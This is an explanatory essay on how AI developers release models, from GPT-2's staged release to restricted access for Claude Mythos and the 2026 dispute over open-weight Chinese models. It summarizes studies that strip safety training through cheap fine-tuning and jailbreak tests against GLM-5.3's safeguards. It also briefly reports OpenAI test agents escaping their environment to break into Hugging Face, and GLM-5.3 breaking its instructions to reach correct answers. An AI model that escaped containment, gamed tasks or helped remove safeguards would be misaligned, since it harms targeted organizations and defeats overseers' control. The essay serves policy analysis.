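*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of options between keeping a model inside the company and letting anybody download it. These options differ mainly in what the developer can still see and undo.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | All use | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
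| Service for vetted users | Organizations that pass a check | Requests and answers | It can suspend a user or withdraw the model |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Requests and answers, from far more people | The same, and it can tighten its filters |
| Weights shared with approved researchers | People who accept the terms | Very little | Nothing, once a copy leaks |
| Open weights | Anyone | Only use of its own service | Nothing, though it can publish a new version |

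Shevlane (2022) used the term *Structured Access* for arrangements in which people can use a model but cannot freely copy or alter it. Typically, one filter checks each request before the model answers, and another checks the answer. The developer keeps records to detect users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. These records somewhat reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps data from users of its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is preparing an alternative that runs the checks on records in the customer's own systems.

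In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and looks for harm before each one. Publishing the weights is the only step that cannot be reversed, so the developer has to learn what it can before then.

Sharing weights with selected researchers is the least stable option. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta released the next version openly that July.

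Developers can also attach a license to open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists licenses that forbid certain uses or require a separate agreement from businesses with revenue above a threshold, in some cases $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. Anonymous criminals can ignore a license, though it can influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation.

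### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could write a passable news story. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It then released larger versions in steps.

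| Date in 2019 | Version released | Parameters (roughly, the number of weights) |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August 20 | Large | 774 million |
| November 5 | Full | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers the larger versions of GPT-2 under a legal agreement. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of ten. The medium version scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. Releasing the full version therefore added little to what a propagandist could already download. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

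By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They had trained it on a dataset they had to reconstruct, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The full model was therefore effectively secret for about six months, although OpenAI waited almost nine to release it.

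OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) had found people discussing misuse on public forums but little sign that they had carried it out. The best-known abuse was an experiment in October 2019, when Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho, more than half of all those submitted. He later told the government and withdrew them. OpenAI was still withholding the full model at the time, but this did not prevent the experiment.

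Critics took the lack of misuse as proof that the fears were exaggerated. It could also mean that the delay worked, or that criminals still found it easier to write false text themselves. The partners' research was a clearer benefit of the delay, because it gave OpenAI measurements by November that it lacked in February. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only as a service, which let it observe misuse directly instead of searching forums for it.

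### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and build working attacks from them. It did not offer the model to the public. In an outside test, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Simon Willison, an independent developer who is often skeptical of AI companies' announcements, accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

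Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Beyond the free use, the model cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

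On June 2 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Repairing the flaws is harder than finding them, as open-source maintainers' backlog of repairs shows.

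The program was also small. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, but only about 200, or at most 0.1 percent, had them in June. Anthropic said it could not widen access because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

Within two months, however, Anthropic was selling a public version. It now offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos is for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through verification programs. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price.

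The arrangement also let the US government cut off access to the models. That summer the White House raised concerns about a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval. A developer's ability to withdraw a dangerous model also lets a government force it to withdraw a useful one, and defenders who depended on that model had no copy of their own.

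### The case for openness

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that she also sees the technology as a public good. If a few companies control the best models, they can decide what everyone else may ask and what it costs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asks how anyone could trust one group to govern such a technology safely.

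The three-week suspension supports this argument, because nobody could have taken away a downloaded model. But open weights give people less independence than they seem to, because few organizations can afford to train a leading model and everyone else depends on them to publish the next one. A hospital can keep using the open-weight model it has, but it has no guarantee that newer models will be released the same way.

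The second argument concerns security. In an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), technology companies argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections. They add that closed models can also fail or be broken into, possibly in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They compare open models to open-source software, which many programmers inspect and repair. The comparison is weaker for repairs, because people who want to misuse a model can keep the old version.

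In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but their questions set off the models' security filters, so they used an open model instead. The essay *When guardrails go wrong* presents this as a clear case of openness helping defenders. Programs for verified security teams could meet the same need, but only for teams that enrolled before an emergency.

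Researchers need weights to study a model's internal workings, which they cannot do through a chat window. They also need them to repeat experiments, because a company may change or retire a closed model. AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, relies on them for some of its own safety research. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

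Privacy matters most to people whose governments threaten them. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, the company holds her plans, which a government could demand or a spy could steal. She may also lack the credit card the company requires. An open-weight model running on her laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein, who helps activists use AI at the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to act as personal agents.

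Rescorla warns that even a model run locally may behave maliciously if an untrusted developer trained it, and wants trusted developers to offer both hosted and open-weight models. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so limits that discouraged American developers from releasing weights would leave users with fewer alternatives to them.

Restricting only the most dangerous models would leave most of these benefits intact, because none of them requires every model to be open. A dissident needs help with planning and writing, and most businesses need a cheap, reliable assistant. The letter itself recommends efficient, specialized models for everyday work. Researchers who study the restricted models would lose the most.

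### Marginal risk

Openness advocates say that anyone who wants to restrict a model should show how much harm its release would add. This added harm is the marginal risk. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little if the same explanation is in every library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into six steps:

1. Identify who would misuse the model and how.
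2. Establish how large the danger already is without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Show how much an open model adds to the danger, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found most of the studies incomplete. Some had shown that a model could give dangerous information but had not checked whether the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues found a clear marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, partly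 because defenders could use the same tools.

Comparing a release only with the latest rival model can miss harm that builds up gradually. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5 percent more effective than the one before did, together they make attackers about 63 percent more effective (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63), even though no single release looks alarming. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing every release with what was available on a fixed starting date. Even so, a developer can fairly argue that withholding its model achieves nothing if a similar one is already online.

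The two sides also disagree about who should have to provide the evidence. Advocates of openness want it from those who would restrict a release, while their opponents want it from the developer, because nobody can reverse a mistaken release. Testing a model before release costs far less than training it, so it seems reasonable to ask the developers of the most capable models to do it. A small university group whose model is far less capable should have to provide much less evidence.

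### Whether safeguards survive release

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards from an open model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they used one GPU and less than $200 to retrain Meta's model on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The largest version then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

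Closed models are vulnerable too if their developers let customers fine-tune them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). But OpenAI could start screening training data or close an account used this way, while Meta had no way to take back a Llama model that someone had retrained.

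Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that misusers would remove the model's refusals of harmful requests and tested how dangerous the result would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises in which it could run code.

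Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in these fields. The gpt-oss model was only slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI then released the weights. The test is a good example of a marginal-risk assessment, and few people who would misuse the model could match OpenAI's training skill. Its weakness is that it used the methods of 2025, while people can keep the weights and apply better methods to them for years.

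Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a small AI model to check many of them. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did as well on unrelated subjects.

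The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguards. Researchers have since had less success with protein models, whose missing knowledge was easy to restore. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a search engine, which matters more now that models routinely browse the web.

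Filtering training data is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to its general ability to understand and modify software, so a developer could not remove the skill by leaving out a few documents without making the model a worse programmer. Other researchers are trying to build models that resist retraining, but *Media Monitor* cites a recent preprint that found no current method withstands every kind of tampering.

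### The dispute over Chinese models in July 2026

The debate became political when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of American models at a much lower price. Around July 20, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for either.

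Part of the complaint concerned distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. US officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way, and the US Trade Representative called it a form of intellectual property theft. Defenders of open models feared that rules against distillation would also affect developers who had done nothing wrong, because distillation is a common way to improve and test models.

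Days before the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspected the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture through safety rules that would burden their competitors.

NVIDIA's Jensen Huang promoted the industry letter on X on July 24. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. The signatories asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, saying such restrictions would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard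 to trace, and proposed giving defenders equally capable models in response.

Many signatories had a commercial interest in this position. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run open models, and start-ups save money by using open models. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). OpenAI and Google also signed, although they still depend on sales of closed models.

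Anthropic was the only leading AI company that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, whether or not it published the weights.

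Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He conceded that testing would work only if other countries, including China, took part.

He disagreed most sharply with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave the example of a model that helps someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, when developing and distributing a defense would take years. The signatories wrote mainly about cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. Both may be right about their own examples, which is a good reason to test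 each model for specific dangers before deciding whether to release its weights.

Given the statement, the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban is hard to sustain, but Anthropic's proposals would still restrict some open models. If a required test showed that a model was dangerous, its developer would presumably have to keep the weights private or make the model safer before releasing them. Anthropic sells closed models and would probably gain from such restrictions.

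### GLM-5.3

On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks to assess their security and strengthen the safeguards. Selected partners got access first, and Z.ai said that only verified users would be able to use the most sensitive hacking functions. An AI governance researcher told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

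According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. Z.ai published the weights at the end of the month, and its restrictions on sensitive functions then depended on safeguards that users could attack on their own machines.

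Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, depending on the test, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

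Anthropic has a financial reason to discourage the use of open models. A programmer who writes as jyn noted this in *a year to fix security* but thought the company was right. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, it broke its instructions to reach the right answers, which is a reason to be careful with its benchmark scores.

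Lambert answered Anthropic on October 6. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Asking for evidence of harm is fair, but a month is a short time, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used.

Lambert became less certain within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he wrote that a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October marked the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. However, a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack, and defenders with closed models also find many flaws. The evidence so far shows that GLM-5.3 made a dangerous ability widely available, but not how much damage people have done with it.

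Kimi K3 shows that a strong open model need not be good at attacking software. American and British government testers gave it 41 tasks from the ExploitBench test, and it could not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of an attacker's choosing, in any of them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. Weeks later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only two closed models on the same test. How the developers chose to train their models probably explains part of the difference, so a company that wants to publish a capable model can at least avoid training it to attack software.

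### What a lead of three to seven months is worth

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. Raschka put the lag at about three months overall, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead found a longer lag in general ability than in hacking: the model, released in June, matched a closed model from December in general ability and one from February in hacking. In Anthropic's own test, the later GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Anthropic had predicted in June that rivals would need another six to twelve months.

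The value of such a lead depends on how fast defenders can act. Large software companies fix most reported flaws within 90 days, so even the shorter lead is useful to them. Volunteer projects with thousands of unfixed flaws need much longer. If a new vaccine takes years to develop, a seven-month lead hardly helps, and only a restriction that every capable developer followed would give enough time. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for most defenders to do much.

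Some security researchers conclude that policy relies too heavily on keeping the best models from attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants to move beyond that approach, and Rescorla thinks stopping sophisticated misusers is impractical. They would concentrate on limiting the damage. The short lead supports their view, but restriction can still give defenders a few months' head start on attackers with every new generation of models. Defenders would lose that head start if the leading companies published their weights on the day they finished a model.

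Restriction may also help preserve American companies' lead. Amodei argues that distillation allows Chinese companies to come within months of American ones with far fewer chips. Rivals can collect answers from a public service by opening many accounts, but this would be harder with a model that only 200 vetted organizations can use. GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview quickly, which suggests that this protection is limited.
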